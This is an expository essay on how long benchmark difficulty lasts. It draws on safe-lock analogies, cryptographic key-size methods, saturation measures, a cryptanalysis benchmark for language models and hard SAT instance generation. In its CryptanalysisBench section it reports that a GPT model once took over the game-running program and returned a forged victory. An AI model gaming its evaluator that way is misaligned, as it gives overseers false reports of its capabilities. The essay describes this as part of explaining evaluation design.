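# How long a benchmark stays hard when its solvers keep improving

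## What a hardness margin is and why a benchmark needs one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for marking the answers. Developers run their systems on it and publish the scores, which other people use to compare systems, follow progress and sometimes decide whether a system is safe to release. The scores tell us little if a system can do well without the ability the designer meant to test, or if every good system gets nearly full marks. Designers therefore make the problems harder than current systems can handle, and the *hardness margin* is how much harder they are. The margin shrinks because systems keep improving after the benchmark is finished.

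### A safe as an examination

Suppose a locksmith wants to know which of her apprentices can manipulate a safe lock, which means working out the combination by dialing trial numbers and noticing the effects of small imperfections in the mechanism on the dial. She puts a slip of paper in a safe, sets a three-number combination, spins the dial and gives each apprentice two hours and no tools. Whoever brings her the slip passes.

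The safe with that particular combination is an *instance*, one concrete problem. Each apprentice is a *solver*, a term that also includes fixed algorithms and learned AI systems. Manipulation is the *intended route*, the way of solving the instance that uses the ability being tested. A *cheap attack* is any way of getting the slip that takes less effort than manipulation or needs no skill at it.

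The obvious attack is to guess the combination. The dial has 100 marks, which would allow 1,000,000 three-number combinations, but *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) shows that the real number is much smaller. Locks tolerate small dialing errors, which leaves as few as 40 distinct positions on the dial, and part of the dial is unusable for the last number. Manufacturers also advise owners to avoid combinations that do not look random. An owner who follows this advice chooses among 111,139 combinations on one of the better locks and 22,330 on the loosest. According to Blaze's *Safecracking at the NSA*, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had earlier arrived at 38,720 for government locks. Even these smaller numbers are far too many to try by hand in an afternoon.

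The same analysts also described how some people, who find numbers hard to remember, pick a six-letter word and convert it with the letters on a telephone keypad, so that SECRET becomes 73-27-38. The NSA had blacked out more than half of the paper, and Blaze inferred this part from the title and what remained. Only a few hundred permissible combinations come from words, and the analysts' list of common ones has 176 entries. Trying them all takes less than two hours. If the locksmith chose her combination this way, an apprentice with the list can pass without any skill at manipulation. An apprentice who watched her set the lock can also pass without that skill, in a single attempt.

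To measure the margin, assume that an apprentice can dial 300 combinations in the two hours, one every 24 seconds. The margin against each attack is the number of attempts it needs divided by the number available, on a logarithmic scale. It is usually measured in *bits*, where n bits represent a factor of 2 to the power n.

| Attack | Combinations to try | Margin over 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
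| Guessing among all marked combinations | 1,000,000 | 11.7 bits |
| Guessing among combinations in real use | 38,720 | 7.0 bits |
| Trying common words | 176 | −0.8 bits |
| Having seen the combination | 1 | −8.2 bits |

A locksmith who judges her safe by the dial alone believes she has a margin of nearly 12 bits. If her combination is random and secret, the margin is 7 bits, so pure guessing succeeds about once in 129 examinations. If her combination is a common word, she has no margin, and she couldn't tell this from the outside of the safe.

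### Hardness depends on the solver

No single problem is hard in itself, because for any problem with an answer there is a program that stores the answer and prints it. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) works through the consequences for cryptographic hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. There are more texts than strings, so some pairs of texts must share a string, and a short, fast program that prints such a pair must exist. But people may not know any such pair, and so may be unable to write the program. Rogaway argued that when cryptographers call a hash function secure in this respect, they are describing what people know how to do. The claim that no AI system can solve a benchmark is of the same kind, so it needs a date.

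Theorists can keep part of the everyday intuition by measuring the length of programs instead of their running time. *Instance complexity* is the length of the shortest program that answers one instance correctly and, on every other instance, either answers correctly or returns "don't know". *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* defines an instance as hard if no such program is much shorter than one that simply contains the instance. This is a real sense of hardness, but it is little help to a benchmark designer, because the answer key to 200 questions with four options each fits into 400 bits and a large model can store a great many such keys.

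In practice, people measure hardness against particular solvers, and a better solver can make hard problems easy. Researchers in the 1990s studied the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a closed tour through a network that visits every point exactly once. They reported that the hard random networks clustered around the density of links at which such tours begin to exist. In *The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*, Vandegriend and Culberson (2011) described a search program that discarded useless links earlier and restarted when it got stuck. It easily solved every random network of this type that they tried between 100 and 1,500 points, including those at the critical density. The difficulty that earlier researchers had seen there therefore came largely from their own search methods. Other families of networks, such as generalised knight's tours,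 did stay hard for the new program.

When several solvers are available, it makes sense to measure an instance's hardness by the running time of the fastest. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, define the hardness of an instance for a set of solvers as the minimum of their running times. One of their test cases is a logical formula stating that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no two sharing a hole. Two well-known solvers did not finish within the 60-second limit. A third, with a preprocessor that detects symmetries, refuted the formula in 0.009 seconds, so its hardness for the three solvers together is 0.009 seconds.

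Because the margin is a minimum over solvers, adding solvers can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Testing a problem against five solvers therefore gives an upper bound on its margin. The true margin, against everything anyone might try, may be much smaller. For example, Fravel and colleagues bred a formula to occupy three solvers for at least 12 seconds, but a fourth solved it in 0.63 seconds.

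### Hard for the cheap attack, possible for the ability

A test can be too hard to separate skilled solvers from unskilled ones. Blaze describes a grade of safe lock, Group 1, that should withstand an expert manipulator for at least twenty hours. If the locksmith uses one in her two-hour examination, every apprentice will fail, however skilled. Giving them more time would not obviously help, because exhaustive search should be the best attack on such a lock, and the examination would then measure patience rather than skill. An ordinary Group 2 lock would work better, because a practised manipulator can open it and a novice normally cannot.

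A benchmark has to satisfy the same two conditions. Low-effort attacks must fail on its instances, and the ability under test must be enough to solve them. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave an early formal version of these conditions for the CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from programs. At least a proportion α of people must pass with a probability greater than β. Any program that passes with a probability greater than η must yield a solution to a hard AI problem, meaning one that no current program solves and that the research community agrees is hard to solve. Under this definition, anyone who writes a program that beats the test has also advanced the field.

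They also ruled out tests whose difficulty depends on a secret. In their example, a test shows a paragraph that either comes from a private book or was generated by a program, and asks whether it makes sense. Someone who had the book could score well without any progress in understanding language.

The gap between people and programs can start small, because a designer can widen it by repeating the test. If the best program passes a CAPTCHA one time in ten, requiring two passes in a row lowers its success rate to one in a hundred. Repetition also makes people fail more often, since a person who passes nine times in ten gets through both rounds only 81% of the time.

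The one partial exception to the requirement that somebody be able to solve the instance is an unsolved problem with a *verifier*, a program or procedure that can decide whether a submitted answer is correct. Such a problem measures nothing today, because every solver gets the same mark, but it may measure something later. In the safe example, the slip of paper makes verification possible because the locksmith can recognise her own handwriting without knowing how to manipulate a lock. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems on this principle.

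### Units, and how long a margin lasts

Bits suit attacks measured by the number of attempts or computing steps. For tasks that people also do, human working time is often a more natural scale. Safe ratings have long used it, with one grade of lock rated for twenty hours of expert manipulation and another for up to two. The AI counterpart is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. If an instance takes an expert eight hours and the best system has a horizon of one hour, the margin is three doublings. One can also place systems and problems on a common ability scale, estimated from many test results, and state the margin as the number of points between the best system and the problem. There is no fixed conversion between these units. A thousandfold increase in computing is about 10 bits, but one has to measure how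 many points of ability it adds.

Whatever the unit, the *erosion rate* is the amount of margin that solvers erase each year through faster hardware, better methods or more training. The *lifetime* of the margin is the margin divided by the erosion rate. If the locksmith allowed tools that doubled in speed every year, her 7-bit margin would shrink by 1 bit a year and last seven years.

The division assumes a steady rate, but someone trying to open the lock can improve suddenly. Blaze estimates that a mechanical dialer gets through the word-based combinations in under two minutes, while a person needs up to two hours. An apprentice who buys a dialer therefore gains a factor of roughly 60, or 6 bits, in a day. Safe ratings have the same problem. Testers drill a sample under conditions that favor the burglar and record the time, but Blaze points out that this time is even an approximate lower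 bound only if nobody later invents better tools.

The margin needed depends on the use. A safe that withstands 30 minutes of drilling is enough if no one gets 30 unsupervised minutes with a drill, but cryptographers usually demand margins that put an attack beyond any conceivable computer. AI benchmarks have tended to have margins closer to the safe's. The host of an Epoch AI podcast remarked that most benchmarks now last a matter of months.

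### Saturation, and what people want a hard benchmark for

A benchmark whose margin has run out is approaching *saturation*, the state in which the best systems score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions. If the leading systems are statistically indistinguishable but score well below the maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

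Their measure of saturation is less strict than their definition. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best systems on a benchmark by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. From this ratio, R, they compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. But the index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can also count as saturated when its top systems all score about 40%.

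The index also treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, to stop very large tests from dominating. On such a test, a lead of 91% over 89% gives an index of about 0.8. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that using the full count hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stay in the same class. So the finding that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others looks solid, but the count of 29 depends a good deal on the settings.

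Whether saturation matters depends on what the benchmark is for. One use is ranking models, so that people can quickly tell whether a new one is better than the last. For ranking, the instances should be around the level of current systems, with some they can solve and some they can't, because a benchmark can't rank models that all score zero or all score 100%.

The other use is to show that a system cannot do something, in which case a row of zeros is the informative result. A bank that hires the apprentices to test its vault wants all of them to fail, whichever route they try, because it needs to keep out burglars with a word list as well as those skilled at manipulation. The bank's main risk is a false failure, which happens when the apprentices are tired, badly equipped or not really trying. False passes from easy attacks do the most damage when a benchmark is used for ranking. Saturation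 also makes a benchmark useless for ranking only gradually, whereas a single genuine success disproves a claim of inability.

Both uses need the margin to last, and the designers of the CAPTCHA saw early why that would be difficult. A cryptographer who fears that an opponent can factor 1024-bit numbers can switch to 2048-bit ones. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that AI problems as they defined them have no similar parameter to increase, and that many AI researchers expected all of the hard ones to be solved eventually. This is manageable for a CAPTCHA, because the answer is due within moments and a website can switch to a new type of problem when the old one is broken. A benchmark's designer usually has to fix the margin at release, because people want to compare scores on the same questions from year to year. Meanwhile, the solvers are trained systems that improve every few months and may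 have seen the benchmark's questions, or similar ones, in training. Can a margin fixed in advance last against such solvers, and if so, for how long?

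## Choosing difficulty from the cost of known attacks

For decades, cryptographers have had to set security margins in advance. Someone who encrypts medical records today may need them to stay secret for twenty years, and she can't lengthen the key on copies that an eavesdropper has already stored. The key therefore has to be long enough from the start to withstand the computers and methods available twenty years later. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) sets out a procedure for choosing such keys. A benchmark designer can follow it too, as long as the attacks are algorithms and she can estimate how much computation they need.

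### From a list of attacks to a parameter

The procedure starts with a list of every known attack and its cost as a function of the parameter that the designer controls. For a symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share one secret key, the parameter is the length of the key. Exhaustive search, which means trying keys until one works, takes about 2^(b−1) attempts on average for a key of b bits. For RSA, a widely used public-key system, the parameter is the length of a large public number, the modulus. Anyone who finds its two prime factors can read the messages. If trying every possible factor were the best attack, a 112-bit modulus would be about as safe as a 56-bit cipher key. But there is a much faster method, the number field sieve, whose running time for a modulus n grows roughly as

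exp(1.9229 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The designer sets the difficulty according to the known attack that needs the least computing. In 1999, researchers used the sieve to factor a 512-bit modulus with less than a fiftieth of the computing needed to search for a 56-bit key, although they needed far more memory. Cryptographers measure difficulty in *bits of security*. A scheme has n bits if the fastest known attack takes about 2^n basic steps.

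The designer also needs to know how many steps an attacker can carry out. Lenstra and Verheul started from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1977 cipher with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it was safe enough for commercial use until 1982. On that assumption, breaking DES took more computing power than a commercial attacker had in 1982. A user who trusted DES for longer, or for less time, can change the year. Lenstra and Verheul rejected the alternative of requiring an attack to be a million times harder than breaking the largest key publicly broken so far, because the factor of a million is arbitrary and because they assumed that unpublished attacks run years ahead of published ones.

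The remaining step is to allow for progress between the starting year and the end of the intended lifetime. By default, Lenstra and Verheul assumed that the computing power one can buy for a dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For RSA they added an allowance for better algorithms, which halve the cost of an attack every 18 months. They made no such allowance for symmetric ciphers, because they expected users to abandon any cipher for which someone found an attack faster than exhaustive search. The key length that a symmetric cipher needs in year y is then

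56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits,

which comes to 90 bits for 2026. The corresponding RSA modulus has 2,236 bits.

Suppose a designer wants a problem to last ten years and believes that the best-equipped attacker can perform 2^60 steps today. If hardware and algorithms each gain one bit every 18 months, each adds 6⅔ bits over the decade, which raises the attacker's reach from 60 bits to 73⅓. She rounds up and picks the smallest parameter for which the best known attack takes 2^74 steps. This gives her a hardness margin of 14 bits, which lasts ten and a half years at an erosion rate of 1⅓ bits a year. If she also expects budgets to double once in the decade, she needs 75 bits. If she expects faster hardware but no better algorithms or larger budgets, she needs only 67.

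### How far to trust the allowances

Lenstra and Verheul checked their hardware assumption against machines for finding DES keys. A 1980 design would have cost $50 million and taken two days per key. At their growth rate, a $1 million machine should have needed about six hours in 1993. An actual $1 million design from that year would have needed three and a half hours, so the assumption was off by less than a bit. But a $130,000 machine built in 1998 took 112 hours, about 24 times the extrapolated time. They attributed this error of 4.6 bits to the machine's small scale.

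Their assumption that algorithms improve at a steady rate fitted the history of factoring well. Starting from a factorization of 1988 or 1994 instead of the one from 1999 hardly changes the recommended sizes. They listed fifteen improvements to factoring and related methods since the early 1970s, so the steady rate was an average over many small advances.

Other attacks have improved much faster. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) reports that the cost of lattice sieving, the core of the main attack on several newer public-key schemes, fell by 9.79 bits a year over eight years. At that rate, the designer's ten-year allowance for better algorithms would last about eight months. Lenstra and Verheul's allowances cover only gradual progress, and they warned that a single bright idea could make a system worthless, as had happened to the knapsack ciphers of the 1980s.

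Cryptographers can protect themselves to some extent by using longer keys than the formula requires. Official minimums are well above the 90 bits it gives for 2026. Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, lists 112 bits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and 128 from the French and German security agencies. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, a 128-bit key would be long enough until 2075. The extra length is practical because each added bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the honest user's.

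Lenstra and Verheul could deliberately choose low estimates throughout for the resources an attacker would need, because the worst result was a key somewhat longer than necessary. A benchmark designer needs a more accurate estimate, because some solver has to be able to pass.

The designer also has to consider attackers who do only part of the work. Someone who searches a tenth of the possible keys has a 10% chance of finding the right one. Against elliptic-curve systems, a tenth of the expected work gives only a 1% chance, and the number field sieve produces nothing until it finishes. With 100 instances open to exhaustive search, a solver with a tenth of the computing needed for each one would solve about ten. A designer who wants scores near zero therefore needs several bits more than are needed to rule out a complete attack.

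### What counts as a step, and what nobody has proved

Estimates of the difficulty of the same attack can differ by more than a hundred bits, depending on which resources are included. Gupta and Rana give the example of ML-KEM-768, a NIST standard for exchanging keys that should also resist quantum computers. NIST compares its strength with that of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, with a 192-bit key. If only time is counted, the best classical attack on ML-KEM-768 takes 2^186 steps, so the scheme is 6 bits weaker than AES. If time is multiplied by memory, the result is 2^318, and ML-KEM-768 is 126 bits stronger. In their model, it becomes the stronger of the two once memory has about 4.5% of the weight of time. Anyone giving a figure in bits should therefore say which resources it includes. A benchmark designer has an advantage over a cryptographer, because she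 can fix the solver's processors, memory and time in the rules.

These figures all come from attacks that somebody has found. Gupta and Rana call the gap between the claimed security level and the best known attack the *attack margin*, and the gap between the claim and the best proven lower bound the *evidential margin*. For a scheme with a claimed strength of 128 bits, a best known attack that takes 2^126 steps, and a proof that rules out only attacks of fewer than 2^10 steps, the attack margin is 2 bits and the evidential margin is 118 bits. Smaller margins are better, because they measure how much of the claim lacks support. For practically every scheme in use, including AES and ML-KEM, they estimate that the evidential margin is nearly as large as the claim itself.

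The designer in the example likewise has a 14-bit margin only over known attacks. If nobody has proved that solving her instances takes even 2^60 steps, she has no proven margin. Such proofs rarely exist because they would have to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. For a family of ciphers with ever longer keys, a proof that no efficient algorithm can recover the key would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open problem in mathematics.

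People can usually prove only weaker results. They may show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving another problem whose own hardness is unproven, or they may prove a bound for a restricted class of attackers. For example, Pollard's rho method, a standard attack on systems that use discrete logarithms, is essentially the best possible for attackers who ignore how the computer represents the numbers. Lenstra and Verheul called this result comforting but said they knew of no practical situation to which the restriction applied.

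### CryptanalysisBench: published ciphers as test questions

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) uses estimated attack costs to set the difficulty of a benchmark for language models. The benchmark has 191 tasks, and in each one the solver tries to break one cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes were entries in four NIST competitions, for block ciphers, hash functions, lightweight encryption and encryption that resists quantum computers. The designers meant their schemes to be unbreakable, so none contains a weakness planted for the solver to find.

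The solver, a language model that can run programs, reads the scheme's source code and has two hours to write an attack program. A separate computing environment holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules permit. The verifier then runs the attack program against fresh secrets. In some tasks, the program only has to choose between two possibilities, so a guess succeeds half the time. In those tasks, it must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about 0.13% of the time. Separating the solver from the secret matters because in an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the games and returned a forged victory, which the verifier accepted.

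Tier 1 consists of 49 schemes for which someone has published a practical attack. It tests whether a model can find or remember an attack and carry it out. Tier 2 consists of 142 schemes. Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack on 138 of them, and the known attacks on the other four were too slow for Tier 1. Most Tier 2 schemes are far too hard to break at full strength, so the benchmark also includes three weakened variants of each. The easy variants should take an attacker 2^30 to 2^40 operations, the medium ones 2^40 to 2^60 and the hard ones 2^60 to 2^80.

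The attack program can run for up to two hours, and the models worked with eight processor cores. At a billion simple steps per core per second, that comes to about 2^46 steps. A model that knows a suitable attack should therefore be able to break the easy variants. Some medium variants fall within the limit and others exceed it. A hard variant should need at least 2^14 (about 16,000) times the available computing.

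### Why the targets are difficult to hit

Weakening a scheme by a chosen amount requires a parameter that changes the work of an attack in small steps. RSA's modulus length is one such parameter. Near the size recommended for 2026, adding about 43 bits doubles the work needed to factor the modulus. A cipher's key length is also convenient, since one more bit doubles the work of exhaustive search.

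The number of rounds in a cipher is a much less convenient way to set difficulty. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts study versions with fewer. The best attacks on five, six and seven rounds take roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 time, so no number of rounds gives an attack time between 2^60 and 2^80. A designer who needed 2^74 would have to use seven rounds and accept 2^100.

Fluri and colleagues used AES with four, five and six rounds, as is customary in the field. Breaking even the strongest of these takes only about 2^40 operations, which is the top of the range intended for easy variants. The label "hard" therefore refers to different levels of difficulty for different schemes.

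Most of the other schemes had no commonly used weakened versions. For these, Fluri and colleagues gave the specification to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to propose variants in the three cost ranges. They call the process brittle because it is hard to confirm that a variant has the intended strength. Some variants were much too weak for reasons unrelated to the original design. One weakened hash function ignored the later parts of the message. A variant of another scheme reduced one parameter but left a part of the program that depended on it at full size. Each of the five models they tested had eight or nine successes due to such flaws, mostly on easy variants.

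A different scoring rule can make a benchmark less sensitive to weak instances. In *BloQBench*, Papadopoulos and Ayanzadeh (2026) propose a factoring test that quantum computers might one day pass and ordinary computers should not. They generate numbers at random so that nobody, including the designer, knows the factors, but this also makes many of the numbers easy to factor. They expect 19 out of 119 numbers of 4,608 bits to be infeasible for ordinary computers. If each number independently has this chance of about one in six, the probability that none of them is hard is about one in a billion. A solver must factor all 119 to pass, so the easy numbers don't make the test passable as long as at least one is hard. In CryptanalysisBench, by contrast, each weak variant adds to the score. The drawback of BloQBench's rule is that it gives only a single pass or fail, so it can't rank solvers that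 factor some of the numbers but not all.

### What the five models achieved

Fluri and colleagues tested three Claude models from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The team had access to Claude Mythos 5 because three of its members work at Anthropic. They couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the evaluation. The table gives the share of tasks for which each model produced a working attack in at least one of two runs.

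| Tasks | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Scores fall as schemes are designed to take more computation to break, but not in the way the computation estimates would suggest. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, full-strength schemes were almost as easy as the hard variants, because most full-strength successes didn't depend on how much computation it takes to break the design. The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited programming errors in the published code and two exploited gaps in the specification, and a larger parameter doesn't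 protect against such errors.

The other two cases involved real design flaws. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found how to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme from the lightweight competition, after only two queries. Earlier public attacks worked only on weakened versions of the scheme or needed large amounts of data. An estimate of SpoC's security margin based on those attacks would have been wrong by nearly the whole claimed strength. The other scheme, KINDI, had a published proof that it resisted attackers who can have messages of their choice decrypted. Mythos 5 recovered the key under those conditions, which exposed an error in the proof. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, neither flaw had been reported before.

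Genuine cryptanalysis became rare among the weakened variants designed to take more computation to break. Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes this way in their easy versions, and the other four models broke between 13 and 21 each. In the hard versions, Mythos 5 broke about eight and the others essentially one each. Two hours of computing should fall at least 14 bits short of breaking a hard variant, so either the model found an attack that takes less computation than estimated or the variant was weaker than intended. The score alone can't distinguish the two. The second explanation fits the hash function FSB, the scheme that most of the models broke at all three levels, because a standard attack remained feasible on every variant.

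### Operations are not the only cost

Counting the operations in an attack leaves out the work of finding the attack and turning it into a program. This work was often the obstacle, even in Tier 1, where the attacks are public. When Fluri and colleagues gave the models the paper or comment that described the attack, the number of schemes Opus 4.8 broke rose from 36 to 45 out of 49, but Sonnet 5 improved only from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. Many of the remaining failures came from unfinished programs or calculations that ran out of time.

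The published attack was not always the easiest either. The one on pqsigrm, a signature scheme, needs around 4,000 queries followed by a long calculation. Sonnet 5 found a way to forge signatures in seconds when it worked without the paper, but when it had the paper, it tried the published attack and ran out of time. A designer who relied on the paper would have considerably overestimated how hard the problem was.

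Fluri and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, a gain of 3 bits in pure computing terms. Its Tier 1 score rose from 42 to 47. The additions included SIKE, a scheme that had survived to the fourth round of its competition. In Tier 2, the number of schemes it broke in at least one version rose from 61 to 75. Across all versions of the Tier 2 schemes, 57 tasks changed from failure to success and 12 changed the other way. In about 49 of the 57, the shorter run had already located the weakness. For one signature scheme, the two-hour run had found an attack that needed 45 processor-hours, which is more than five hours on eight cores. The longer run found a method that worked almost instantly, so 3 bits of extra time reduced the computation needed for the attack by far more than 3 bits.

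New versions of a model can also bring sudden gains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 9 of the Tier 1 schemes, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34. Later improvements within the Claude family were smaller. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 broke 30, 34 and 36. These counts can't be converted into bits a year, but they suggest that the smooth allowance for better algorithms, which suited factoring, poorly describes solvers that learn to write working attacks between one version and the next.

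The models may have earned part of their Tier 1 scores by recalling published attacks. To test this, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. The best attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of the six models in this experiment. The attacker sees results that combine one secret with different public values, and having more values makes the attack faster. The published attack takes less than a minute with 127 values, about an hour with 15 and about 33 hours with 11. Changing the number of values therefore gives much finer control over difficulty than changing the number of rounds in AES.

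Two models succeeded with an unlimited supply of values. Two others, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, failed with the unlimited supply but succeeded with 150 values and with 25, so individual results probably depend a good deal on chance. No model succeeded with 15 or 11 values, and none reproduced the published method. The successful models used simpler algebra, which in its best form needs about 24 values, and the failures at 15 and 11 are consistent with that limit.

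### Tightening the variants

Fluri and colleagues plan to add stronger variants as models solve the present ones, moving step by step toward the original schemes. This would restore the margin, but it relies on the same estimates of attack difficulty that proved unreliable the first time. They also expect that uneven steps may create plateaus, where scores stop rising while models continue to improve. These plateaus could be large. On AES, a model whose capacity grew from 2^40 to 2^80 steps would break no more rounds unless it found a better attack, because the known attack on seven rounds takes 2^100 steps. Nobody knows how many Tier 2 schemes have a practical attack, so the highest achievable score is unknown, as is the point at which the tier is saturated.

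For the longer term, the benchmark has a separate challenge set of seven well-studied ciphers, including AES, each with as many rounds as the best published attack can handle. The estimated work for these attacks ranges from about 2^61 for 14 of Speck's 22 rounds to 2^148 for 7 of ChaCha's 20 rounds. These estimates come from the literature, so they don't depend on a language model's judgement. With two hours on eight cores, a solver would have to reduce the work of the published attack by a factor of roughly 2^15 to break the Speck version, and about 2^53 to break seven-round AES.

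## Making hard instances whose answers can be checked

Answers to a cipher benchmark are easy to mark because the computing environment holds the secret key. A designer who makes up her own instances has no such key, and if an instance is hard enough to defeat every solver, she may be unable to solve it herself. Then she can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a good example of how designers deal with this problem, because researchers have been building hard SAT instances since the early 1990s.

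A SAT instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three entries each, such as "A is true, or D is false, or G is true". Solving it means choosing values that make at least one entry in every clause correct. Checking a proposed solution takes a single pass through the list, but checking a claim that no solution exists can take far more work, because the solver has to supply a proof. Fravel and colleagues note that proofs by resolution, a basic rule for combining clauses, are exponentially long for formulas like the one about 12 pigeons and 11 holes.

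3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Cook and Mitchell (1997) point out that three is the smallest clause length that makes the problem NP-complete. A program can solve any formula with two entries per clause in time proportional to the formula's length. But NP-completeness concerns only the worst instances, and a designer needs a generator that produces hard instances nearly every time.

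### Random formulas near a threshold

The simplest generator picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Crawford and Auton needed several million formulas for their experiments and chose random ones because they can be generated in any size and in practically unlimited numbers.

The difficulty parameter is the ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is low, almost every formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, almost no formula has a solution and a solver soon runs into a contradiction. The hard formulas are in between. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) made this pattern well known, and *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reproduces it for formulas with 75 variables. Near 4.26 clauses per variable, the share of formulas with a solution drops steeply,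 and the median number of decisions the solver MiniSat makes is highest.

The figure of 4.26 is a numerical estimate. According to *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019), mathematicians have proved the exact position of the threshold for clauses of two entries and for sufficiently long clauses, but not for clauses of three. In *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, Lundow and Markström (2017) used simulations and one unproven assumption to put the three-entry threshold at no more than 4.262.

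A rule of thumb that Gomes and Walsh describe places such thresholds where the average number of solutions is about one. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula rules out an eighth of all assignments, so the average falls to one at 5.19 clauses per variable, which is above the actual threshold of about 4.26. At 4.26, random formulas with 200 variables still have about 2^36 solutions on average, although something like half of them have none. The average is so high because a small number of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

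Gomes and Walsh also explain why formulas near the threshold take so long to solve. A typical solver guesses the value of one variable, simplifies the formula and continues with what is left. Near the threshold, the smaller formula looks much like the original, so the solver must make many more guesses before it can tell whether the first one was wrong. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) adds that the peak is an average over formulas with a solution and formulas without one. As the ratio rises, those with a solution become harder and rarer, while those without one become easier and more common. On this account, the hardest formulas with a solution have ratios above the threshold, where a random generator hardly ever produces a formula that can be solved.

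The designer wants formulas that have a solution, because she can check a solution in one pass. Formulas generated at the threshold are a mixture of ones with and without solutions, and she has to solve every formula to sort them. She can therefore only use formulas small enough for her own solvers, and her advantage over the solver she is testing is that she can take longer.

Being near a threshold doesn't guarantee difficulty either. Connamacher (2012), in *The Satisfiability Threshold for a Seemingly Intractable Random Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, observes that most of the random problems with a known threshold are easy to solve. One of them is 3-XOR-SAT, in which each clause fixes whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true. Like 3-SAT, it has a sharp threshold, and according to Lundow and Markström its solutions form the same kind of clusters. Researchers had suspected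 these clusters of making 3-SAT hard. But the clauses of 3-XOR-SAT are linear equations, which a program can solve by elimination, as in school algebra.

Small changes to the generator can also affect difficulty. Gent and Walsh found that formulas with clauses of mixed lengths are typically orders of magnitude easier than formulas of the same size whose clauses are all the same length. Fravel and colleagues cite an example from the computer scientist David Johnson about the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. When the distances are random and differ by direction, instances generated in the usual way get easier as the number of cities grows, so a designer could not make them harder by adding cities.

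### Choosing the answer first

A designer can know the answer to an instance without solving it if she picks the answer first and builds the instance around it. For 3-SAT, she can choose an assignment, generate random clauses and throw away those that the assignment violates. This assignment is called a *planted solution*, and the remaining clauses can reveal information about it. The three literals in a clause (variables or their negations) can be true or false under the planted assignment in eight combinations, and she has removed the one in which all three are false. Each literal is true in four of the remaining seven. A variable planted as true therefore appears without a negation in four sevenths of its clauses instead of half. At 4.26 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 13 times, and a majority vote over those appearances gets roughly 70% of the values right before any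 search begins. More careful constructions correct for this bias.

*Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (Hen, 2026) describes a generator that multiplies two primes and produces a formula whose solutions encode the factors. The primes are the planted solution, and checking an answer takes one multiplication. The generator represents each binary digit of the unknown factors by a variable and writes long multiplication as clauses. Every digit of one factor is multiplied by every digit of the other, and the columns are then added two entries at a time, with a carry to the next column after each addition. The generator then fixes the digits of the result to those of the known product.

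For 143, which is 11 times 13, the formula starts with 168 variables and 552 clauses, some of them redundant. The last binary digit of 143 is 1, so both factors must be odd. The digit before it is also 1, so exactly one factor has a 1 in that place. Such deductions reduce the formula to 29 variables and 102 clauses. Before simplification, the number of variables grows with the fourth power of the factors' length, reaching nearly 494,000 for two 27-bit factors.

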